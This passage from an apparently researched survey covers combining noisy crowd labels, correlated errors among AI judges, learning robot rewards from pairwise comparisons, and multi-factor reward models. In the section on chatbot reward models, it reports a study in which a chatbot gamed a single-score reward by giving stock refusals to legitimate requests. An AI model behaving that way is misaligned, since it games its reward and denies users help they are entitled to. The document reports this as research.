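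A worker with accuracy $a$ has odds of $a/(1-a)$ of being correct, which is 3 for A, 1.4 for B and 4 for C. If left and right are equally common, the chance that "right" is correct for pair 4 is 3/(3 + 1.4), or 68%. When workers agree, we multiply their odds. On pair 2, A and C have combined odds of 3 × 4 = 12 against B's 1.4, so "left" has a 90% chance of being correct.

The next round uses these probabilities in place of the first guesses. The estimated accuracies become 74%, 55% and 76%, and the chance that "right" is correct for pair 4 rises to 70%. Later rounds barely change that chance. The method breaks the tie in favour of the worker with the better record, and also shows that this label is less certain than the others. In a real project, estimates like these would need far more than four answers from each worker to be reliable.

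Dawid and Skene's full method also allows for workers who lean towards one answer. It estimates $\theta_{j,k,y}$, the probability that worker $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $k$, and $\pi_k$, the share of examples whose true label is $k$. If worker $j$ answered $y_j$, the probability that the true label $z$ is $k$ satisfies

$$P(z=k \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}.$$

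Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this overrules the majority. Only 20% of examples belong to category 1, and two of three annotators choose it. The first of these two picks category 1 for 75% of the examples that belong there, but also for 40% of those that don't. The second does so for 65% and 30%. The third annotator, who chose category 2, makes that choice for only 10% of the examples in category 1 and for 80% of those in category 2. The two products are

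$$0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768,$$

so category 2 has an 89% chance of being correct. Part of the reason is that category 2 is more common, but the third annotator would still win, at 66%, if the categories were equally common.

Under the same formula, a spammer who picks category 1 nine times out of ten, whatever the example shows, has no effect on the result. A worker who always gives the wrong answer to questions with two possible answers is as useful as one who is always right, because the method reverses their answers. But if too many workers do this, the method can't determine which group is answering correctly.

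Researchers have since developed many variations, some of which account for differences in difficulty between examples. Vaughan describes a comparison of 17 such methods in which different methods did best on different datasets, and the original method was fairly robust.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Pairwise comparisons have a structure that these methods ignore. If workers say that door A is open wider than door B, and B wider than C, then A is probably open wider than C, even if nobody has compared them. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses this by giving every item a score $r$. The probability that a worker picks item $w$ over item $l$ is

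$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the workers' answers most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so a door's score doesn't give its angle in degrees. The model assumes that workers make more mistakes on close pairs, which is more realistic for doors than one fixed error rate.

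A team can therefore rank many items without comparing every pair. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The 9,150 photographs make almost 42 million possible pairs, but the dataset has only about 250,000 comparisons. The basic model's scores still ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly by actual age.

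Shejole and colleagues also studied a version that learns each worker's reliability along with the scores. For worker $s$, it replaces $r_w - r_l$ with $\beta_s(r_w - r_l)$. A good worker has a $\beta_s$ of 1, someone who clicks at random has 0, and someone who deliberately reverses their answers has −1.

Estimating workers' reliability raised accuracy on the photographs only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The people who collected the dataset had already removed workers who failed check questions about pairs with large age gaps, which left few bad workers to find. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages is harder to read, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%, and an older method that also estimates reliability reached 70.0%.

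The benefit was much clearer when the researchers added simulated spammers to the photograph data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side and some reversed their answers. As the share of spammers rose to 44%, the basic model's rankings became much worse, while those from the versions that estimated workers' reliability worsened least. But estimating reliability requires data, and in simulations with few comparisons and no hostile workers, the methods that estimated it lost some accuracy.

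### Asking again or labelling something new

With 1,000 answers, workers can label 1,000 examples once each or about 333 examples three times each. Repeated labeling is usually better for a test set, because wrong labels would make the test unreliable. For training data the choice is harder, since a system may learn more from many noisy examples than from a few clean ones. In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) used theory and simulated workers to identify three conditions that determine which approach is better for training.

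Whether to label new examples or collect more labels for the same ones depends partly on how flexible the system being trained is. Suppose a system has to learn the age at which people count as senior citizens, and the true cut-off is 65. A system that can only learn a single cut-off will get close to 65 even if many labels are wrong, because it can't fit the individual mistakes. It benefits more from new examples, especially of people near 65. A system that can divide ages into any number of ranges may learn from one wrong label that 42-year-olds are senior citizens, so repeated labels help it more. In simulations with 500 answers from workers who were right 75% of the time, simple classifiers did best with one label per example, while more flexible ones, such as decision trees, did better with repeated labels.

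The benefit of voting also depends on how accurate the workers are. The majority of three independent votes is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, where $p$ is each worker's accuracy. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 55% to 57%, from 75% to 84%, or from 95% to 99%. Repeating labels helps most when workers are moderately good, because excellent workers don't need checking and very poor workers would need many more than three votes to produce a reliable label.

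The last condition is the budget. Lin and colleagues found that repeated labels did better when the budget was small, because a few noisy examples could easily mislead the system. Single labels did better when the budget was large, because the errors began to average out over many examples. For decision trees, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 answers when workers were right 75% of the time, and at about 4,000 when they were right 55% of the time.

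The researchers also tried 12 real datasets with simulated workers and a simple classifier. When the workers were 55% accurate, repeated labels did better on five datasets, the ones with at least 100 input features. A simple classifier becomes more flexible as it gets more features, so this result fits the first condition.

These results are a guide to the trade-off, but the exact thresholds won't carry over to other systems. Lin and colleagues assumed that all workers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes. When workers differ in accuracy, repeated labels also show who is reliable. Today's neural networks for images and text are far more flexible than the classifiers in these experiments, which favours repeated labels. However, teams often train them on much more data, which favours new examples.

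### Learning reliability during training

If each example has only one label, there are no votes to combine. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating workers' reliability while training a language model on the labels. The model can learn the probable answer from other workers' labels on similar examples, so the method can compare each worker's label with the model's prediction.

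For example $x$ with $K$ possible answers, the method assumes that worker $i$ gives the label $y$ with probability

$$\beta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Here $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the language model's prediction and $\beta_i$ is the worker's reliability, from 0 for a worker who guesses to 1 for one who is fully reliable. Training adjusts both to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

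Suppose the model gives a 95% probability that a comment is a personal attack, and a worker says it isn't. If that worker's $\beta$ is 0.9, the formula gives their answer a probability of 9.5%, and training moves the prediction toward the worker's answer. If their $\beta$ is 0.2, the formula treats most of their answers as guesses and gives this one a probability of 41%, so the same disagreement moves the prediction about 19 times less.

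The table gives test accuracy for a medium-sized model on four datasets with real workers' labels. The first two methods combine the labels before training. The third trains on every label and treats all workers as equally reliable.

| What the model had to recognise | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | All labels, equal weight | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.9 | 91.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
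| Toxic comments | 66.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 86.7 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 61.5 |

With one label per example, REALM scored 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. REALM learns which raters to trust, so it gained nothing on emotions, where all the labels came from trained raters of similar quality.

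The gains on the other datasets are probably larger than most teams would get. Ghiasvand and colleagues built their training data from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, and left out those in between. A team that screens its workers would already have removed many of the worst ones.

The method also has trouble estimating workers' reliability on questions with two possible answers, which include most pairwise comparisons. A random guess is right half the time on such questions, so guessing is hard to tell apart from knowledge. In one simulation of these questions, REALM estimated a reliability of only 0.28 for a worker who was right 90% of the time. It still ranked the workers correctly, and the trained model was more accurate than with ordinary training. But a team shouldn't use these estimates to measure its workers' accuracy, and certainly not to decide whom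 to pay.

### Rules written by experts

The same mathematics can combine labels from rules instead of people. In data programming, an expert writes short programs called labelling functions, each of which labels the examples it applies to and skips the rest. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for this, using the example of finding sentences in medical papers that say a chemical causes a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. If it does, the function labels the sentence "yes" when the chemical comes first and "no" when the disease comes first. Otherwise it skips the sentence. Another function looks the pair up in a database.

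Snorkel treats each function like a worker of unknown accuracy and estimates its reliability from how often it agrees with the others. In the simplest version, it then adds up the weighted votes

$$f(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\lambda_j(x),$$

where $\lambda_j(x)$ is 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for no answer. A function that is right 73% of the time gets a weight of 1, and one that is right 82% of the time gets 1.5. The system turns the result into a probability and trains a neural network on it. On six tasks, networks trained this way scored 0.5 to 5.5 points higher than networks trained on unweighted averages of the votes.

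The network can also learn to handle cases that no rule covers. One paper described "myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". None of the 33 functions gave an answer for the pair of magnesium and myasthenia gravis, but the trained network correctly classified magnesium as the cause of the condition.

Ratner and colleagues tested whether writing functions to label data was a better use of time than labelling it by hand. They invited 15 researchers, mostly from biomedical fields, to a workshop and asked them to write functions that find married couples in news articles. The participants had about seven hours of instruction, including 2.5 hours to write functions. For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on about 2,500 hand labels, the number that crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

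The participants' models had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on crowd labels. Eight of the 14 participants who submitted functions had models that matched or beat the crowd-label models. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the results depended heavily on who wrote the functions.

The study supports the idea that a few hours spent on general rules can replace thousands of individual answers. It doesn't show how much subject expertise helps, because the biomedical researchers who took part had no special knowledge of who is married to whom. They could all program in Python, which many experts can't. The result is mainly of historical interest now that a language model can label a short text for a tenth of a cent without anyone writing a program.

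Snorkel's developers also found that users often wrote several versions of the same rule. This can lead a system that assumes the rules are independent to produce very wrong accuracy estimates. Ratner and colleagues give the example of ten rules, five of which always agree with each other and are right half the time. The other five are independent and right 99% of the time. Because the first five always agree, the system estimates that they are 100% accurate and that the other five are 50% accurate. Snorkel therefore looks for rules that agree suspiciously often and allows for the overlap.

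### When most workers make the same mistake

Workers can also make the same mistake without copying each other, if a question misleads them. Suppose a team asks, "In which picture is the block further to the robot's right?" In 90% of pairs, the camera is behind the robot, so the robot's right is also the viewer's right, and each worker is correct 80% of the time. In the other 10%, the camera faces the robot and the directions are reversed. Most workers don't notice, and only 30% answer correctly. The table shows how many labels are wrong after a majority vote.

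| Votes per pair | Ordinary pairs | Reversed pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 83.7% | 13.6% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 87.4% | 11.7% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Extra votes correct the careless mistakes but make the misreading more likely to win the vote. The overall error rate can't fall below 10%, however many votes the team pays for. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that as votes increase, the error rate approaches the share of examples on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

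The Dawid–Skene method doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A worker who reads the question correctly will disagree with the majority on the reversed pairs, so the method will rate this worker as less reliable. Check questions catch the mistake only if they include reversed pairs and if someone who understands the question wrote the answer key.

In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) paid students to label how visible Mount Fuji was in webcam pictures. "Cloudy" meant that clouds covered a substantial part of the mountain, and "obscured" meant that the mountain was mostly or completely hidden. For pictures that one of the researchers had labelled "cloudy", 59% of the students' votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". Collecting more votes per picture would have made the majority label disagree with the researcher's label more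 often.

The students may not have been wrong, however. When the same researcher labelled 232 of the pictures again three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed. The boundaries between the categories were too vague for the students or the researcher to apply consistently. When Bible and colleagues grouped the four visibility categories into good and poor, agreement between the students and the researcher rose from 49% to 90%, a larger gain than extra votes could have produced.

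AI models share even more of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

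At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth about 2.6 independent votes. The models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, compared with the 94% that Kohli estimated for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and other weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models and people understood the question differently.

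Asking the same model several times helps even less. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used AI models to predict how individual people would vote and ran each prediction five times. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the voters, so the repeats could correct very few errors.

Different models can still be worth combining. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but beat each of its judges alone. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a different family helped more than adding another prompt. But a panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question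 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A team that relies on agreement won't notice errors of this kind, because workers agree on the wrong labels as much as on the right ones. The team needs an expert to answer a sample of the questions independently, including unusual cases such as the reversed camera.

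## Training a system on comparisons of factors

A team has to turn thousands of comparisons, such as which of two doors is open wider, into something a robot can learn from, because the comparisons alone don't tell it what to do. Weakly-supervised control, the method in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, does this in two stages. It first trains an encoder on these comparisons, a network that turns a picture into one number per factor. The robot then sets itself goals in terms of those numbers, practises reaching them, and gets a higher reward the closer it comes.

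### Learning one number per factor

Each training example is a pair of pictures $(s_1, s_2)$ with one binary label $y_k$ per factor. The label is 1 if the second picture has more of that factor. For example, if the second picture shows the door open wider in a darker room, the label is 1 for door angle and 0 for brightness.

Training involves three networks. The generator $G$ produces a picture from $K$ random numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$, each sampled from a standard bell curve. The discriminator $D$ scores how closely a labelled pair of pictures resembles the real labelled pairs. The encoder $e$ reverses the generator by estimating $z$ from a picture.

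The generator draws its pictures in pairs, from two sets of numbers $z$ and $z'$. The labels for a generated pair come from the numbers themselves, so $\hat y_k = 1$ if $z_k < z'_k$. Training adjusts the discriminator to make

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(s_1, s_2, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z), G(z'), \hat y)\big]$$

as large as possible. This is the average score of real pairs minus the average score of generated ones. Training adjusts the generator the opposite way, to raise the score of generated pairs. The encoder learns to maximise

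$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log e(z \mid G(z))\big],$$

which is high when it assigns a high probability to the numbers that really produced each generated picture.

The labels tie each number to its factor. Suppose the first number should control door angle and the second brightness, and the two draws are (0.3, 0.5) and (1.2, −1.0). The labels are then 1 and 0, so the second picture should show the door open wider in a darker room. A generator that swapped the numbers would draw a narrower opening in a brighter room. Both pictures might look realistic, but they wouldn't match their labels, and the discriminator learns from the real pairs to give such mismatches a low score.

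These formulas follow the theory of Shu and colleagues, who developed this stage. Lee and colleagues print the objective with different signs and with zeros in place of $\hat y$. This appears to be a slip, because zeros would remove the link between the numbers and the labels.

Once the encoder is trained, the other two networks are no longer needed. The encoder learns only from generated pictures, so it can work on real scenes only if the generated ones resemble them. That resemblance is hard to achieve with a small dataset. Lee and colleagues used 256 or 512 pictures for each task, while dSprites, a standard research dataset of simple shapes, has 737,280.

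### Why pictures alone don't identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network can't, in general, find the factors without labels, although skipping the labels would be cheaper.

A simple case shows why. Suppose door angle $a$ and brightness $b$ vary independently, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

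$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The values $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator could compute $a$ and $b$ from $u$ and $v$ and draw the same pictures equally often. But changing $u$ alone would both move the door and change the light. The pictures fit both descriptions equally well, so a method that has only the pictures can't determine which description separates the factors.

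According to the theorem, there are infinitely many such mixtures whenever there are two or more independent factors, even if the factors don't follow a bell curve and are, for example, spread evenly over a range. A method could still succeed if its built-in assumptions happened to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels.

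Comparisons can rule out the mixtures. In the example, an encoder that output $u$ instead of the door angle would put a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order, and even a few hundred labelled pairs would make this easy to detect.

### What comparisons guarantee

Shu and colleagues worked out how much the labels guarantee. Their names for the two checks on a disentangled representation are consistency and restrictiveness. Write $I$ for the factor in question, $\setminus I$ for all the others, and $e^*$ for a perfect measuring device that reads the true factors from a picture. The number $z_I$ is consistent with its factor if

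$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_I(G(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(G(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})) \big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

In words, if we keep the number for door angle and redraw all the others, the door in the picture doesn't move. The number is restricted to its factor if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_{\setminus I}(G(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(G(z'_I, z_{\setminus I})) \big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

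Here we redraw only the number for door angle, and nothing except the door changes.

Comparisons on one factor guarantee consistency but not restrictiveness. For example, a generator could set the door angle to $z_1$ and the brightness to $z_2$ when $z_1$ is positive and $-z_2$ when $z_1$ is negative. It could still produce every combination of door angle and brightness as often as it should, with correct door labels. Fixing $z_1$ keeps the door still, so $z_1$ is consistent. But moving $z_1$ from just below zero to just above it can suddenly turn a bright room dark, and labels about doors can't reveal this fault.

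If a system is trained on comparisons of every factor, and each number is consistent with its own factor, then brightness depends only on the brightness number, and changing the door number can't affect it. Lee and colleagues write that the method is "guaranteed to recover the true disentangled representation under mild assumptions", but that holds only if the user has labels for every factor that varies. A team could also add a different kind of data, such as pairs of pictures in which only the door has moved, which guarantee restrictiveness.

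The weaker guarantee may be enough for controlling a robot. Shu and colleagues prove consistency for the encoder as well as the generator, so the encoder's number for door angle depends only on the door. In the example with the flipped lighting, the encoder would still give the correct door angle in any light. The robot's reward uses only the numbers for the relevant factors, so it doesn't matter whether the remaining numbers are tangled. This is probably why the robots learned well even without labels for hand position and lighting.

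The guarantee assumes that the generated pairs match the real ones exactly and that every factor is visible in the picture. Neither assumption holds for a few hundred pictures in which a robot arm sometimes hides a block. Networks can also do better than the theory guarantees. Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models that Shu and colleagues trained for only one of the two properties on a single factor. They attribute this to built-in tendencies of the networks but leave the full explanation open.

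### Practising on self-chosen goals

In the second stage, the robot practises without any further labels or feedback from people. The user has already marked the relevant factors $\mathcal{I}$, such as the two coordinates of the blue object. The program runs the encoder on the labelled pictures and records the smallest and largest value of each relevant number. It can then pick a goal at random from that range:

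$$z_g \sim \text{Uniform}\big(z_{\mathcal I}^{\min},\, z_{\mathcal I}^{\max}\big).$$

For some attempts, it instead takes a picture from the robot's earlier experience and uses the encoder's reading of that picture as the goal. After each action, the robot gets the reward

$$r_t = -\big\lVert e_{\mathcal I}(s_{t+1}) - z_g \big\rVert^2,$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the picture after the action. The reward is the negative squared distance between where the relevant factors are and where they should be. If the goal is (0.5, 1.0) and the encoder places the blue object at (0.1, 0.7), the reward is −(0.16 + 0.09) = −0.25. Pushing the object to (0.5, 0.7) raises it to −0.09. The hand, the other objects and the lighting don't enter the calculation.

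The program can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aims for a wide-open door but opens it only slightly, the program can store the attempt again with the slight opening as the goal. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, turns the failure into a successful example of a different task. After training, the user shows the robot a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal of the same kind.

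The reward measures distance, but the labels give only order. The numbers get their scale from the bell curve. In the ideal case, if the door in a picture is open wider than in a share $q$ of all pictures, the picture gets the number $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, the point on the bell curve with that share below it. If door angles are spread evenly over their range, the same movement changes the number more near the ends. Opening the door from 50% to 60% of the range changes the number by 0.25, while opening it from 85% to 95% changes it by 0.61. This unevenness does little harm when only one factor is relevant, because the reward still rises whenever the door gets closer to the goal.

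A more practical weakness is that the encoder stays fixed while the robot practises. If the robot gets into a situation unlike any in the original pictures, the encoder may represent it incorrectly and reward the wrong behaviour. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting more labels during practice, but they didn't try this.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Lee and colleagues compared weakly-supervised control with three earlier methods, HER, RIG and SkewFit. The robot also sets its own goals in these methods, but the numbers come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures without labels. All the methods started with the same pictures. Weakly-supervised control learned faster, and its lead grew as the scenes gained more objects and changing light.

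The encodings show why. With three objects on the table, the blue object's true coordinates had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.15 with the best-matching numbers in the autoencoder, compared with 0.96 and 0.92 for the encoder trained on comparisons. The autoencoder did track one coordinate of the robot's hand well, with a correlation of 0.95, probably because the arm takes up more of the picture than a small block and so matters more for reconstruction. A robot that practises on the autoencoder's goals therefore spends much of its time on tasks that nobody will ask it to do.

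Two variants of SkewFit help to show where the improvement came from. The first kept the autoencoder's goals but measured distance with the new encoder. It did slightly better than SkewFit on harder tasks but worse than weakly-supervised control, so choosing the right goals to practise on mattered a great deal. The second also trained the autoencoder to predict the exact factor values, which provide more information than comparisons, but it too did worse than weakly-supervised control.

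Lee and colleagues take the second result as evidence that disentanglement is important. But that variant still used all of the autoencoder's numbers for its goals and rewards, including those unrelated to the blue object. A fairer test would have trained an ordinary network to predict the blue object's position and used only that prediction for goals and rewards. Without this test, as one of the paper's referees pointed out, we can't separate the benefit of disentanglement from the benefit of the user specifying which factors matter.

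#### How many labels the method needs

The table shows how the encoding improved with more labelled pairs in the most crowded pushing scene, which has three objects and changing light. The figures are correlations between each factor's true value and the value the encoder gives it.

| Labelled pairs | Hand, x | Blue object, x | Blue object, y | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
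| 256 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 2,048 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The encoder learns lighting and hand position from very few labels but needs more for the small objects. About 1,024 pairs, less than 1% of the possible pairs of 512 pictures, were generally enough for good performance on all the tasks in this test. The easier tasks needed fewer. With changing light, 128 pairs were enough for the door-opening robot to beat SkewFit. Each pair in the crowded scene has nine labels, so 1,024 pairs require 9,216 answers. Comparing only the blue object's two coordinates would require 2,048.

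In a lifting task, the correlation for the object's height was only 0.69 with 1,024 pairs, lower than for the other factors. The simulator left the object on the table in about 80% of pictures, so in roughly 64% of pairs both objects were at the same height and the comparison carried little information. A team that expects many ties could choose pairs in which the factor is more likely to differ.

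#### Wrong labels and real pictures

To test the effect of mistakes, Lee and colleagues corrupted some of the labels at random. The encoding's correlation with the true factors was around 0.8 when 5% of labels were corrupted, and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 at 10%. As a rough guide, an encoding with a correlation of 0.8 puts about one pair in five in the wrong order, and one with 0.65 more than one in four.

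This is a fairly strict requirement, since a majority vote among five workers who are each 80% accurate is still wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. The experiment also measured only the encoding, so it doesn't show whether a robot could still learn the tasks. Random errors are also relatively harmless compared with systematic ones. If most workers misread "right" when the camera faces the robot, the encoder can learn their mistake.

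The results were weaker on the pictures of the real robot. Lee and colleagues trained on 1,029 of them and tested on the other 256, and the correlations for block position were between about 0.52 and 0.75. They consider this promising, but they didn't train the real robot with the encoding.

These labels came from the simulator and, for the real pictures, from one person. The experiments show that a system can learn from labels simple enough for a crowd to give, but not how well it would learn from a crowd's actual labels.

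### Robot rewards from comparisons since then

Comparisons have since become a common way to train reward models for robots, usually without named factors. Developers still have to convert these comparisons into a reward, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

*Robometer* does this on a large scale. Its training data contain more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, as well as of people. The model watches a video, reads the instruction and learns three things together, so its training minimises a sum of three errors:

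$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal L_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The first loss measures how badly the model predicts which of two attempts better follows the instruction. The second concerns how far the task has progressed at each moment, and the third concerns whether it is finished.

*Robometer* obtained the comparisons without new human labels. It paired successful recordings with failed ones of the same task, and recordings of the right task with recordings of a different task. It also played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

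In the developers' tests, adding comparisons improved how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, a model that learned only from progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including recordings of failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. When a real robot practised one task for 45 minutes or less using the model's rewards, its success rate rose from 20% to 85%. With a competing reward model, it reached 55%.

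The progress part of the training, however, assumes that a successful robot advances steadily, so a frame halfway through the recording counts as 50% progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 systems that judge robots on 1,117 videos of real attempts. The best systems ranked whole attempts well, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how much of the attempt had passed more closely than what the robot had achieved. Comparing door angles avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on which picture came first.

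#### Comparing attempts one factor at a time

The method in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to weakly-supervised control. Annotators watch two videos of a robot side by side and say which is better on each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. If the task is to move toast to a plate, the robot might use a spatula but drop the toast in one video, and succeed with its bare gripper fingers in the other. Annotators can easily say which attempt is more hygienic, even though it's hard to say which is better overall.

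The reward model is a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each criterion, so the chance that one attempt beats another on speed depends only on the difference between their speed scores. The model receives the name of the criterion in ordinary words, so it can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean much the same thing. The robot then trains on recorded attempts, each with its scores written into the instruction. It learns which actions go with which scores, so the user can later ask for high scores on the criteria they care about. The table shows success rates on four real tasks, with 20 attempts for each method and task.

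| What the robot learned from | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in the right bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and its own successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Preferences on each criterion | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

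The third row is the most informative comparison because the overall-preference method had about as many labels there as the per-criterion method, except on the shorts. Collecting more overall-preference labels barely helped.

The average somewhat exaggerates the benefit because, in the cube task, the robot had to use one of three bowls and the user could not tell the robots trained by other methods which one. Without that task, the averages are 73% for preferences on each criterion and 39 to 40% for the best alternatives, which is still a large difference. The advantage was also smaller in one simulated task, where the robot had to put two objects into the correct boxes. With the same number of labels, overall preferences gave 79% success and separate criteria 84%, a difference within the margin of error.

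Separate scores allow new combinations of behaviour. In another simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on one of two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow attempts for the left peg but only slow ones for the right. When the user asked for the right peg and high speed, the robot placed the nut there faster than in any recording. It could also switch to the left peg without retraining. A single overall score couldn't support such requests, because it combines speed and location.

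Asking about several criteria also makes better use of annotators' time, because they watch each pair of videos only once. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,477 labels for 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Torne and colleagues report that an overall preference took about 1.85 times as long to collect as a label on a single criterion. At that rate, collecting five labels for a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as collecting one overall preference.

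Someone still has to choose the criteria. The researchers fixed them in advance for three of the four real tasks. For the toast task, annotators wrote their own and produced 41 different labels, but the robot's final instructions used only five criteria. When the robot practised folding shorts over several rounds, annotators first judged whether each fold happened and later judged wrinkles and alignment. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira observed with language models. The project team collected the preferences, and the paper doesn't mention crowd workers, so the method still needs a test with people who don't know the robot.

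### Separate scores for chatbot answers

Chatbot developers also train reward models that score each factor separately, though usually on ratings, such as those in the HelpSteer datasets, instead of comparisons. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents an early model, ArmoRM, that predicts 19 separate qualities of an answer. A second network weights each quality according to the prompt. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a simpler method for judging research questions, which uses human annotations to train one score per objective and adds the scores to get the reward.

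Keeping the scores separate can prevent a system from exploiting its reward. *Pragma-VL* (2026) reports that when the reward model produced only one score, a chatbot that handles text and images learned to give similar stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests, and its performance fell far below its starting level. The better-performing design scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a constant refusal should get a low score for helpfulness even though it may look harmless. Another design brought only small improvements, so the way a system combines its scores matters too.

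Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, built a model that gives each answer five scores: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage, and faithfulness to the context and tone. They first trained a language model on about 95,000 ordinary preference labels and then froze it. From its internal activity $h$ on a prompt and answer, five small add-ons compute

$$s_k = 1 + 4\,\sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k), \qquad R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k,$$

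where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each score $s_k$ therefore lies between 1 and 5, and the reward $R$ is their average. A developer who sees a low reward can check which score is responsible.

The larger of two versions chose the preferred answer 68.1% of the time on average across four tests. On the test of human preferences about educational answers, it scored 64.4%, compared with 56.5% for the best competing model of similar size. It computes all five scores in one pass, which made it about 20 times faster than a system that uses a language model to write out a judgement against a rubric.

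People supplied the overall preferences in the existing datasets but played almost no part in choosing or labelling these factors. An AI model wrote rubrics for 70 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, and a second model checked whether each rubric led to the human verdict. Software removed overlapping rubrics, and the first model condensed the rest into 25 criteria under the five headings. Two AI models then rated 20,000 answers on all five.

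Wang and colleagues also tested whether the five scores measure different things by damaging answers in one respect at a time. Each score fell most when the damage concerned its own factor. They conclude that the model disentangles the five factors, but this is a weaker standard than restrictiveness, which would require a factual error to lower the accuracy score and leave the other four unchanged.

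## Testing whether the chosen factors were the right ones

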